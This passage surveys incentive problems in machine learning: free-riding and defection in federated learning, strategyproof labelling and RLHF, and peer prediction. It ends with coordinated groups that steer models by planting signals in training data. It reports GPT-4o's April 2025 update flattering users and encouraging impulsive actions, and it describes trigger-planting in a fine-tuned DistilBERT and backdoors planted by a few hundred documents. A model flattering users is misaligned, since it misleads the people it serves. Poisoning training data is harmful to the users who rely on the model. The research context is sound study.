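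Some collaborations may never start. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a group in which the member with the most data leaves because it gains nothing from the others. The member with the next most data could learn only from the one that left, so it leaves too, and the departures continue until everyone works alone.

The 2021 game-theory work also tested how tempting free-riding is under federated averaging, a common algorithm in which the server averages everyone's changes to the model. Four simulated participants each had 1,600 training images of handwritten characters and aimed for 70% accuracy on their own kind of image. When all four used all their images, they always reached the target within ten passes through the data. When one used only a quarter of its images, it still had a 94% chance of reaching the target in that time. No participant could reach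 70% by training alone with even half of its images.

A second algorithm requests more data from participants that are still short of their targets. Under this algorithm, a participant that cut its contribution to a quarter had only a 45% chance of success, so free-riding was riskier. The researchers chose who would cut back, so the test measured the opportunity to free-ride, not how many participants would take it.

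### Leaving before training ends

Federated training takes many rounds, and hospitals see the model in each one. In *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning*, Han, Patel and colleagues (2023) assume that a hospital leaves for good as soon as the current model is accurate enough on its own patients, which they call defection.

In a simplified version of their example, a model has two parameters, a and b. Hospital A's loss is b and hospital B's loss is a − b, with negative values counting as zero. Training starts at a = 2 and b = 1, so both losses are 1.

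Lowering b would help A and hurt B equally, so the averaged changes lower only a. When a reaches 1, B's loss is zero and B leaves. The server then follows only A's changes, which lower b to 0. This brings A's loss to zero but B's back to 1. B may not mind, because it can keep the model it left with, but the final model harms any other hospital with patients like B's that later relies on it.

Defection can be harmless. If every model that suits data holder A also suits data holder B, B can leave early without harm. But Han and colleagues prove that for any starting point and step sizes, there is a problem where defection causes plain averaging to end with a bad model.

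Their alternative changes how the server combines the hospitals' gradients. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It uses each hospital's current loss and gradient to predict who might be satisfied after the next step.
2. If nobody would be, it averages the gradients as usual.
3. If some would be, it adds up the other hospitals' gradients and removes every part that would change the nearly satisfied hospitals' losses. It then takes a short step in the remaining direction.
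4. If everyone is nearly satisfied, it stops.

In the example, when a is 1.1, the server detects that B is about to leave. From then on it lowers a and b together, which keeps B's loss at 0.1 while A's loss falls. Training ends near a = 0.1 and b = 0, where both losses are small.

The method keeps every hospital slightly dissatisfied until the end, so the final model can miss each hospital's target by a small margin that the server chooses. The proof assumes convex losses, exact gradients and a single model that is ideal for every hospital. It also assumes that the hospitals' gradients never line up, because removing one hospital's direction could then leave the server with no direction in which to update the model. Han and colleagues give no bound on how many rounds the method takes.

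In the defection experiments on CIFAR-10, each participant had mostly photographs from certain categories. With plain averaging, average accuracy peaked at about 46% before anyone left and was around 22% after 500 rounds. Shao reports that in a test with ten participants, the new method kept everyone in training at much larger step sizes than plain averaging could, and the final model was clearly better. The models were neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, so the method can work outside the conditions of its proof.

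A server could also save the model from before the first departure, an option Han and colleagues leave for later work. Saving that model would have avoided the fall from 46% to 22%, but the server would also have given up any further improvement.

### Sharing the cost of labels

Sometimes the records already exist but labelling them is expensive, for instance when each label requires testing whether a drug works on a patient. Cohen and Shao (2023), in *Incentivized Collaboration in Active Learning*, ask when hospitals should share the labelling. They call a joint procedure individually rational if no hospital has to label more records, on average, than it would working alone with its usual method.

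Suppose a drug works only above a certain age, which is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80. One hospital has patients aged 25, 50 and 75, and another has patients aged 30, 45, 55 and 70. Alone, each must test two patients to find out whom the drug would help. Together, they need to test only one patient each. The first hospital tests its 50-year-old, and the second then tests its 30-year-old if the drug worked or its 70-year-old if it didn't.

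A joint procedure that minimises the total number of tests is always individually rational. Suppose it required one hospital to do five tests on average when that hospital would need only three working alone. The hospital could do its own three first, and the group could then run the joint procedure, looking up this hospital's answers instead of testing again. That would save two tests on average, so the original procedure did not minimise the total.

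Finding the best procedure is NP-hard, so people use a greedy method that always tests the patient whose result would split the remaining possibilities most evenly. This method isn't always individually rational. Cohen and Shao construct a case in which a hospital with n patients needs only a constant number of tests alone, but a number proportional to n if it works with another hospital. The other hospital's results change which possibilities remain, and this leads the greedy method to choose worse tests for the first hospital.

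The solution uses the same idea as the proof. The organiser calculates which hospitals would lose by joining and lets them label their own records first, in their usual way. It then runs the greedy method on everyone's records, reusing the labels those hospitals have already made. No hospital does more work than it would alone, and the total work is no greater than under the plain greedy method.

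A hospital can check that joining is worthwhile only if it knows what unlabelled records the others hold, and privacy rules may forbid sharing that information. The method also relies on everyone reporting labels truthfully.

### Paying for data

The most direct remedy for free-riding is to pay for contributions. Procaccia and colleagues consider a planner who assigns each hospital a number of records to contribute, based on what the hospitals report about their patients. Finding the cheapest assignment is NP-hard, but the planner can approximate it. For any two rules that differ on too many of some hospital's patients, at least one record should reveal the difference. The probability that no record reveals it is a product with one factor per record, so its logarithm is a weighted sum of the contributions. Keeping this probability low is therefore a linear constraint, and the planner can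 solve the resulting linear program quickly. With 1,024 rules and a 5% chance of failure, the resulting plan costs at most 3.3 times the minimum.

A hospital could misdescribe its patients to get a smaller assignment. To prevent this, the planner pays each hospital exactly what its records cost, plus or minus a fixed amount. The hospital's net cost is then the same however many records it contributes, so it can't gain by misreporting, which makes the scheme strategyproof. The planner has to know the cost per record and verify that hospitals deliver the records they were assigned, which is difficult when it can't see them.

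The payment scheme also needs outside money, although fixed fees can recover some of it. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with two participants and a planner who uses an approximate plan of this kind, no other payment based on the assigned contributions is strategyproof.

Another idea is to divide the benefits by Shapley value. A hospital's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to everybody's total benefit when the hospitals join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. Payments between the hospitals then give each a benefit equal to its Shapley value, without outside money.

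Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026) prove in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* that rewarding participants by their Shapley value, though it looks fair, generally leads them to contribute too much. A record is worth most when there are few others. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which hospitals could join, including those in which a given hospital joins early, so it rewards extra records partly for what they would have added to a much smaller group.

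The effect can be large. Suppose three identical hospitals in the model each get a benefit of 1 − 1/(1 + r/100) when they contribute r records in total, and each record reduces its contributor's payoff by 0.0003.

| Arrangement | Records per hospital | Average benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 477 | 0.68 |
| Free access to the joint model | 159 on average | 0.78 |
| Shapley payments | 590 | 0.77 |
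| Best joint plan | 300 | 0.81 |

Here Shapley payments lead the hospitals to contribute nearly twice the ideal amount and leave them slightly worse off than free-riding does. When hospitals' data differ, some may do better by training alone.

Alkarmi and colleagues adapt an older mechanism that avoids both problems. Participants propose contributions for everyone and prices for each other's data, and at equilibrium the contributions maximise the total net benefit. No participant is worse off than it would be alone, as long as nobody's data makes another's model worse. The payments cancel out, so the scheme needs no outside money. This is possible because the guarantees hold only at equilibrium, whereas a strategyproof scheme must make honesty the best choice whatever the others do. However, a participant's reward may not match its contribution.

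These payments all depend on quantity or on a known value for each participant's data. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying for quality as well. It measures quality by how far a participant's mix of labels is from a reference mix. If 80% of a hospital's scans are healthy and the reference is 50%, the distance is 0.3. The server can't see the labels, so it bases payments on how the participants' models perform relative to one another. This encourages hospitals to collect the cases they lack, though some may rarely see them.

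### Giving less to those who give less

A federated learning system can reward data contributors with a better model instead of money. Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and colleagues proposed this in 2022, after showing that almost nobody contributes if everyone gets the full model regardless of how much they contribute. Shao objects that such schemes need a formula for how accuracy depends on each participant's data, which isn't available in practice.

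The formula is available for estimating an average. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, use this case to study the further problem that participants can invent data. Suppose 25 hospitals want to know the average of a measurement that follows a bell curve with variance 100. Each hospital's penalty is its squared error plus 0.01 per record it collects.

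In an example with 25 hospitals, each hospital's penalty is its error plus its cost of collecting records. A hospital working alone would collect 100 records, for an error of 1, a cost of 1 and a penalty of 2. If each hospital collected 20 records and shared them, all would have 500 records, and each would have an error of 0.2, a cost of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.4. But a hospital that collected nothing would still get the other 480 records, and its penalty would fall to 0.21. With simple pooling, the hospitals therefore collect only 100 records in total.

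If nobody can invent data, the organiser can make the best plan an equilibrium by sharing the pool only with hospitals that submit at least 20 records. If hospitals can invent data, one could submit 20 fake records, receive the real ones from the others and discard its own fakes. The fake records would also spoil everyone else's estimates. Checking whether the data look plausible isn't enough, because a hospital could collect two real records and generate 18 similar ones.

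Chen and colleagues' mechanism compares each submission with the other hospitals' data:

1. For each hospital, it picks 20 of the other hospitals' records at random and returns them unchanged.
2. It compares the average of these 20 with the average of the hospital's submission.
3. It adds random noise to the other 460 records before returning them. The noise has a variance of more than 20 times the squared difference between the two averages.
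4. The hospital combines its own records with both sets, giving less weight to the noisy ones.

Two averages of 20 honest records each typically differ by about 3, so even an honest hospital receives records with added noise of variance at least 200. Each noisy record is then worth at most a third of a clean one. If a hospital's invented numbers are off by 20, the noise variance is at least 8,000, and all 460 noisy records together are worth fewer than six clean ones.

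Collecting 20 records and submitting them truthfully is an equilibrium under this mechanism. The noise is wasteful, but the total penalty is at most twice the minimum, so each hospital's penalty in the example is at most 0.8, far below the 2 it would face alone.

The guarantee for any one hospital assumes that the others are honest and that all hospitals sample from the same population. If a hospital has unusual patients, its honest data will look different from the others' data, and it will get noisier records in return. The same difficulty arises in robust aggregation, where an unusual bank is hard to tell from a dishonest one.

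### Evidence from working federations

These studies give little evidence about how real federations behave. Shao mentions hospital networks and a schizophrenia study with more than 100 agencies as successes of collaboration, but doesn't report how much each member contributed or whether any held back. The experiments divided standard image datasets among simulated participants, who cut back or left according to rules the researchers set. Such experiments can show how much damage free-riding would do, but not how common it is in real federations.

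Real organisations may have reasons to contribute that the models leave out. In Han and colleagues' model, a hospital that leaves early only saves effort. A real hospital might stay because it signed a contract or hopes to join the next study.

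## Labels and preferences reported by interested people

People who supply labels can influence a model just by misstating their opinions, whereas hospitals that share records can withhold or invent some of them. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) gives the example of Zara, a fashion chain that forecasts demand partly from what its store managers request. The managers' pay depends largely on their own store's sales, and researchers who worked with the chain believed managers often asked for more than they needed when a popular item might run short.

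Suppose three raters score a chatbot's answer. Their true opinions are 2, 4 and 9, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own opinion. If the developer takes the average, honest reports give 5, but the third rater can raise it to 9 by reporting 21. If the developer takes the median, the score is 4 whether the third rater reports 9 or 21. They can change it only by reporting less than 4, which moves it further from 9.

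When scores are averaged, raters can still gain by misreporting even if the scale is limited. If scores must lie between 0 and 10, the third rater reports 10 and the first reports 0. The second rater, expecting this, reports 2 to keep the average at 4. These three reports are an equilibrium. The final score equals the median of the raters' true opinions, but none of the scores the developer collects is a true opinion.

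### Fitting a rule to reported labels

The average minimizes total squared error, while the median minimizes total absolute error. Dekel and colleagues showed that the same difference matters in regression, where the learner fits a function to numerical labels. In their simplest model, each person labels one data point and cares only about the function's value there. ERM with absolute error is then strategyproof for any convex class of functions. With squared error, someone can gain by lying almost whenever the function can't fit every label exactly.

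Under squared error, a label pulls harder on the function the further away it is, so people can move the function toward their true labels by exaggerating. Under absolute error, all labels pull equally hard, whatever their distance. A person whose true label is above the function therefore can't raise it by exaggerating, and reporting a label below it would only pull it down. Groups can't gain by lying either, because if their lies change the function, at least one of the liars ends up worse off.

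The learner needs a fixed way to break ties. With opinions of 2 and 6, every number from 2 to 6 has the same total absolute error. If the learner chose the midpoint, 4, the second person could report 10 and move the result to 6, their true opinion. Dekel and colleagues choose the smallest of the best-fitting functions, which here is 2.

Protecting against lying reduces accuracy. In *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) proved that every strategyproof method has, on some data, at least about twice the smallest possible squared error. Any method whose error always stays close to that of ordinary least squares can therefore be manipulated. The median is an example of a strategyproof method with this larger error. If 51 people report 0 and 50 report 1, the median is 0, with a total squared error of 50, while the average has an error of about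 25.

Minimizing absolute error may not keep people honest when each person cares about several points. Suppose two raters each label three posts as harmful (1) or acceptable (0), and the learner has to give all six posts the same label. The first rater's honest labels are 1, 1 and 0, and the second's are 0, 0 and 1. This is a three-to-three tie, which the tie-break settles as 0, and the first rater thinks that is wrong for two of their three posts. If this rater instead labels all three posts 1, the learner chooses 1, which the rater thinks is wrong for only one.

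Dekel and colleagues' solution, project-and-fit, first finds the rule that best fits each rater's labels alone. It then replaces each rater's labels with the output of that rater's rule and fits a single rule to all the replaced labels. The first rater lied by making this same replacement, so that lie no longer gains the rater anything.

Project-and-fit can make up to three times as many errors as necessary. Suppose the first rater labels 51 posts 0 and 50 posts 1, and the second labels another 101 posts 1. Project-and-fit changes all the first rater's labels to 0, then breaks the resulting tie by choosing 0 for everything. That disagrees with 151 of the original labels, whereas choosing 1 would disagree with 51. No strategyproof method without payments can guarantee a factor below three, even for rules this simple. For ordinary straight lines, project-and-fit isn't strategyproof.

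Payments remove this loss. The learner runs plain ERM and charges each person an amount equal to everybody else's total error. Each person's own error plus that charge equals the total error, so everyone wants to minimise the total, and honest labels let ERM do that. However, groups can still gain by lying together, and many websites can't realistically charge their users.

For classification, Chen and colleagues cite work by Meir and others that found good strategyproof methods in two easier cases, when there are only two classifiers to choose from and when everyone cares about the same inputs. With two classifiers, for example, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to vote for the one they like less.

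### Three or more options

With more options, raters can manipulate the vote. Suppose three raters rank four answers, and an answer earns 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third. Two raters prefer A, then B, C and D. The third prefers B, then A, C and D. Honest rankings give A 8 points and B 7. If the third rater moves A to last place, A drops to 6 and B wins.

Changing the points system wouldn't prevent manipulation. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule doesn't use chance, can produce at least three outcomes and lets voters rank them in any order, it is either open to manipulation or dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their favourite. Gibbard later showed that a rule that uses chance and can't be manipulated must be a lottery over dictatorial rules and rules that only ever choose between two fixed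 options.

The theorem doesn't apply to the median of people's scores because the rankings people can have are limited. For example, someone whose ideal score is 9 can't prefer 2 to 4. Chatbot answers differ in tone, length, politics and much else, so people's preferences among them don't have to follow any such order.

### Raters who train language models

Developers often use human comparisons to train language models, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

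1. Raters see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, to predict these choices. The usual formula for the probability that a rater picks A over B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). If A's score is one point higher, this is 73%.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

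If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the reward model ranks answers by how many comparisons they win. This gives the same ranking as the points system above (the Borda count). The third rater can therefore make B the top answer by claiming to prefer C and D to A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this incentive as a reason to design data collection with strategic raters in mind.

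Some newer methods instead estimate a separate reward function for each rater and maximise the sum. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a single rater can exploit this too. Suppose one rater values only detail and another only warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters report honestly, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, even though B has no value to the second rater.

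One rater who misreports preferences can destroy almost all of the value that raters would get from the chosen answer. Suppose 99 raters mildly prefer answer A, and one rater gets a tiny benefit from answer B. B also has many bullet points, which nobody cares about. The one rater pretends to love bullet points, and B wins although it is worth almost nothing to anyone. Raters never state how strongly they feel, but the reward model infers it from how consistently they choose, so a single rater can appear to have a preference 99 times as strong as each of the others'.

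### What strategyproof training costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The second choice has a total value of 9.9, but a dictatorial rule picks one rater's favourite, which has a total value of 1. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the only other strategyproof rules choose between two fixed answers, which may both be worthless.

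The paper's method avoids this limit by assuming that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently, for example adding warmth without losing detail. It estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature, then takes each feature's median weight across raters. It chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. Because the weights are only estimates, raters can still gain a little by lying. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the gain is at most of order √(d/n), if the comparisons cover the possible behaviours well.

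The bound on lost quality is much weaker. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is √(d/k) + k·√(d/n), where d is the number of features, k is the number of raters, and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. With ten features and 100 raters, the first term is 0.32, and each rater would have to make a million comparisons for the second term to be as small.

The first term also relies on the median approaching the average as the number of raters grows, which needn't happen if opinions are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters slightly dislike jokes, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% love them, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, so jokes would make raters better off overall. The median stays at −0.1 however many raters there are, so the model tells no jokes.

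Voting has the same weakness. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose between two answers to each question. Raters vote on each question separately, and the strength of their preferences doesn't count. Voting this way is strategyproof if each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features. One version follows a randomly chosen rater on each question, and the developer can build it into a single model that gives each answer with about the probability that a random rater would choose it. Its worst-case loss is unlimited, because a majority with weak preferences can outvote a minority with very strong ones.

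The loss may be modest in practice. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the random-rater version on four datasets of real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers (2,387 people). It lost only a limited fraction of the best possible total benefit on each. But on the chatbot data, it left some people worse off than choosing answers at random would have, as did ordinary RLHF and the model with the highest total benefit.

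They also found that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof in this two-answer setting if raters always pick the answer they prefer. If raters' choices vary, a rater who would honestly pick A 60% of the time can gain by picking it every time. The strategyproofness result is consistent with the Borda example, where the developer trains the model to give the best of four answers.

A developer who collects ratings over many rounds can also give more weight to raters who have been accurate. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) proved that such a scheme keeps raters truthful, with regret of order √T after T rounds, whereas regret under simple averaging can grow in proportion to T. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) gives the same √T rate for crowdsourced workers and reports better results than existing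 schemes when fine-tuning language models.

### Paying raters when there is no answer key

Rewarding accuracy is hard when nobody knows the right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data usually have no true label, since two people can legitimately prefer different answers. Peer prediction pays raters based on how their reports compare with other people's.

In the simplest version, two raters judge the same answer and each gets $1 if they agree. Suppose half of all answers are good, and each rater independently judges correctly 80% of the time. Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If one of them always reports the opposite of what they think, that rater's expected payment falls from 68 to 32 cents, so honesty is an equilibrium.

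Calling every answer good is also an equilibrium, and both raters then earn the full dollar without reading anything. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that peer prediction often has such uninformative equilibria and that honesty typically isn't the one that pays most. For judgments with two possible values, they modified the payments so that honesty generally pays more than any other equilibrium.

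Another solution uses several tasks and pays raters based on how often they agree when judging the same answer, minus how often they agree when judging different answers. Honest raters agree 68% of the time on the same answer and 50% of the time on different ones, so they earn 18 cents. Raters who call everything good agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

Some problems remain:

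- **Swapped labels.** If everybody says "good" for bad answers and "bad" for good ones, they agree just as often as honest raters do. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, proved that a large class of mechanisms can't make honesty pay strictly more than such swaps unless the mechanism knows in advance how common each judgment is.
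- **Easier things to agree on.** If half of all answers are long, raters could call every long answer good. They would always agree on the same answer and agree half the time on different ones, earning 50 cents instead of 18. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites a proposal to discourage this by checking some reports against the truth.

A related method adds questions with known answers to the labeling task. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a test in which 90 online workers each compared nine pairs of responses. Two of the pairs had a known answer, because a reward model gave one response a probability above 99.99% of being preferred. Workers earned a bonus for choosing that response in both pairs.

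Such payments mainly discourage carelessness. A rater who wants to change the model may be willing to give up a small bonus, or may answer the obvious questions honestly and lie on the contested ones.

### Honest raters with different aims

If a system serves only one person, that person has no reason to lie about what they want. But few people can say exactly how much weight they put on objectives such as speed, cost and comfort. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen et al., 2023) recovers these weights by asking the user to compare policies, which are complete plans for how the system should act. Each policy's score on every objective is already known.

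For example, suppose a travel planner can save a commuter ten minutes or $10. The planner asks whether the commuter would rather have the ten minutes or a 50% chance of the $10. If the commuter chooses the ten minutes, the next question raises the chance to 75%. Otherwise, the next question lowers it to 25%. Ten questions are enough to find the chance at which the commuter is indifferent, to within 0.1 percentage points. If that chance is 30%, ten minutes are worth $3 to this commuter.

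With five objectives, the planner can compare one with each of the other four in this way, using about 40 questions. Shao and colleagues prove that the number of questions needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. People may find whole policies hard to judge, so a second version shows them two small sets of typical outcomes instead.

All this assumes that people have stable preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often make up an opinion on the spot, especially about values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Strategyproof methods can't correct this, because these raters aren't lying.

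### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment and did not quantify each change's contribution.

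Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

Nothing in this account suggests that users misreported strategically. Those who pressed thumbs-up presumably liked the answer and had no plan to change the model. A median or a vote would not have helped, because those methods protect against false reports, and these reports were honest. OpenAI wanted answers that were good for users, but the ratings measured whether users liked them at the time. The trial before launch couldn't reveal the difference, because it also relied on users' ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model.

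## Groups that coordinate their data to steer a model

The users who rewarded GPT-4o's flattery changed the model without planning to. Users can also change a model on purpose if enough of them follow the same plan, which Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, call algorithmic collective action. A fraction α of a platform's users form a group and alter their data by a common rule. The platform then trains on the mixture

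P = αP* + (1 − α)P0,

where P0 is the distribution of unaltered data and P* is the distribution of the group's altered data. The smallest α that achieves a given rate of success is the group's critical mass. Unlike in strategic classification, the users lead the Stackelberg game, and the platform responds by training.

### Planting and erasing signals

Suppose a platform has 100,000 freelancers' résumés and trains a classifier to label each person's main skill. A group of 500 members put an unusual dash in their résumés and label themselves web developers. They have planted a signal if the model learns to label résumés with the dash "web developer". Their success rate S(α) is the share of all users who would get that label if they added the dash. Hardt and colleagues proved that

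S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ · ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε).

- ξ is the share of unaltered résumés that already contain the signal.
- Δ is how strongly those résumés favour another label. It is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely label and that of the group's label, so it is at most 1.
- ε is how far the classifier is from the best one for the data it sees. It is 0 for a perfect classifier and must be below 1/2.

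When Δ is 1, ε is 0 and ten outsiders also use the dash, the formula reduces to 1 − 10/500, so the group succeeds at least 98% of the time. Raising ε to 0.1 lowers this guarantee to 97.5%. If ε is 0 but 400 outsiders use the dash, the guarantee is only 20%.

The proof uses the fact that a perfect classifier gives every possible résumé its most common label. The group therefore fails on a résumé only if outsiders outweigh it there. The outsiders with the dash have a total weight of ten résumés, so they can outweigh the group on at most 10/500 of its data.

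The platform's size matters only because it affects how many outsiders use the signal. This resembles the finding that a few hundred documents can install a backdoor in a language model regardless of corpus size. However, the theorem assumes that the classifier knows the whole distribution, while a real model needs enough examples to learn the pattern.

If members can't change their labels, for instance because clients assign them, only members who really are web developers add the dash. If every possible résumé has a probability of at least p of belonging to a web developer, the guarantee for a perfect classifier is 1 − (1 − p)ξ/(pα). With the same 500 members and ten outsiders, the guarantee is about 82% when p is 10%, but there is no guarantee when p is 1%.

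A group may instead want to erase a signal, so the model ignores a feature. For example, video makers might not want a video's length to affect its ranking. Each member keeps their features but changes the label to whichever would be most likely if the length were unknown. Let τ be the average amount by which knowing the length changes the label's probabilities. Against a perfect classifier, a share of 2τ/(0.1 + 2τ) of users is enough for 90% success. That share is 17% if τ is 0.01 and 50% if τ is 0.05.

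Erasing the link between length and ranking takes more people because everybody else's data still support it, whereas hardly anyone's data contradict a link that depends on a rare dash. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) finds the same asymmetry when a group tries to break an existing association.

### The résumé experiment

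Hardt and colleagues tested planting on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform, using 25,000 for training. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, more than 2,000 times under different conditions to predict which of ten IT skills each person had. Group members inserted a rare dash every 20 words in their résumés and changed their label to a target skill. To measure success, the researchers put the dash in every test résumé. The group controlled the predictions almost perfectly with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

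When members could change only their text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that had the target skill, which was between 1% and 5% of all the training data. The model then included the target skill in its predictions, but didn't reliably rank it first. The theory suggests that p was too small, because most résumés left little doubt about their labels. When the researchers randomised some of the training labels, the text-only method controlled the top prediction much better.

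Training the model for longer made it easier to steer. The spacing of the dashes hardly mattered.

A group also has to persuade people to join, even though outsiders who hear about the dash can use it too. Suppose success is worth 1 to a member and 0.6 to an outsider, and joining costs 0.2. Members gain 0.4 more from success than outsiders do, so joining is worthwhile only if the group's success rate is above 50% (0.4 × 50% = 0.2). Below that rate, somebody such as a union would have to subsidise membership.

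### Mistakes and rival groups

Some members will get the instructions wrong. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with a curly bracket as the signal and had some members use another character, such as an exclamation mark. In one setting, 0.5% of users took part, and those who used the wrong character also reported a random label. As these errors became more common, success fell from nearly 100% to just under 60%. It fell much less when members used the wrong character but still reported the correct label.

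A group that supplied 0.25% of the 20,000 training résumés with a 10% error rate did better than a group that supplied 0.5% with a 40% error rate. The smaller group supplied about 45 correct résumés and the larger group about 60, so the larger group's mistakes seem to have done harm beyond reducing the number of useful résumés. An organiser may gain more by explaining the plan clearly than by recruiting more people.

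Rival groups can do similar damage. Suppose another 200 freelancers use the same dash to mean "designer". The bound from Karan and colleagues subtracts a further 200/500, so the original group's guarantee falls from 98% to 58%, and the rival group has no guarantee. Even groups that used different characters and different target labels reduced each other's success in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), perhaps because the model treated the characters as similar.

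*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to any number of groups. Suppose it takes 2% of users to outweigh everybody else's data, and four groups have 1% each. If all four plant the same signal with the same label, they count as one group of 4% and succeed. If their signals don't overlap, each group has only 1% and none is guaranteed to succeed. If they use the same signal for four different labels, they cancel one another out, even if they all grow at the same rate.

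The 2026 framework lets each group calculate a guarantee from its own data and limited information about the others. Battiloro and colleagues tested it on synthetic and US census data, with two groups that together controlled 30% of the records. Gradient-boosted trees, a common type of classifier, met the guarantee in all 60 configurations, though in 17 of them the guarantee was so weak that any result would have met it. Logistic regression missed it in two of the 60, where a linear model fitted the data poorly.

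### Anticipating the next model

Users can also try to outguess one another. A job applicant might expect everyone to add the keywords that a screening model rewards, predict that the retrained model will stop rewarding them, and choose different ones. In *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*, Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2025) proved that this gains users nothing in the long run. Under the usual conditions for convergence, retraining reaches the same stable model however many steps ahead users think, and thinking further ahead only speeds up convergence. If each round of retraining brings the model four times closer to the stable one when users respond to the current model, it brings it 16 times closer when they all think one step further.

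A group can change the next model, whereas an individual can only predict it. How much the group gains by coordinating depends on how its aims relate to the platform's. It gains nothing if the aims are the same, because people acting alone already do as well as possible. It also gains nothing if the aims are exactly opposed, because moving the model harms the group as much as it helps.

Coordination can help a group a lot when its aims partly overlap with the platform's. Suppose the platform wants to predict ratings accurately, and the raters want it to predict five stars for a certain restaurant. If they all report five stars, the platform will predict five stars because that is the accurate prediction.

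A larger group can get a worse result than a smaller one. Suppose a platform estimates an average, outsiders' numbers average 0, and the group wants the estimate to be 1. If members report 10, a group with 10% of users moves the estimate to 1, but a group with 20% overshoots to 2. Zhu and colleagues found this kind of overshooting in simulations with credit data. When the group's aims were directly opposed to the lender's, its members did best in a very small group, even when larger groups chose the best plan for their size. The model changed little in response to a small group but adapted to a large one.

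### Promoting a song with playlists

A group can steer a model without using false labels or meaningless symbols. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studied fans who each add one song by a little-known artist to a playlist they already have. The researchers took a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had used and trained it on a public collection of Spotify playlists, altering a random sample of them.

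Placing the song at the same position in every playlist hardly worked, so they tested two other plans:

- **Before a popular song.** Members find the most common song in their playlists and put the new song directly before it. They repeat this with the remaining playlists. This concentrates their effort on similar contexts, which helps because a song gets no recommendations unless it reaches the top of the list.
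- **After a rare song.** Members put the new song after the least common song in each playlist. Nearly half of the songs in the collection appear only once, so a single placement may be all the evidence the model has about what follows.

With as few as 60 playlists, the group got the song recommended up to 25 times as often as expected from its share of the training data. At that rate, a song in 0.01% of playlists would be recommended for 0.25% of them.

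Other users' recommendations stayed largely intact. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's new recommendations displaced a relevant one. The losses were spread over artists of varying popularity, and no single competitor appeared to lose the most. These results come from simulated fans, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) leaves an app for coordinating real fans to future work.

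Some groups may be able to steer a model without waiting for it to be retrained. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) reports that a few coordinated users can make a deployed model more accurate and fairer by altering its inputs, without knowing its architecture.

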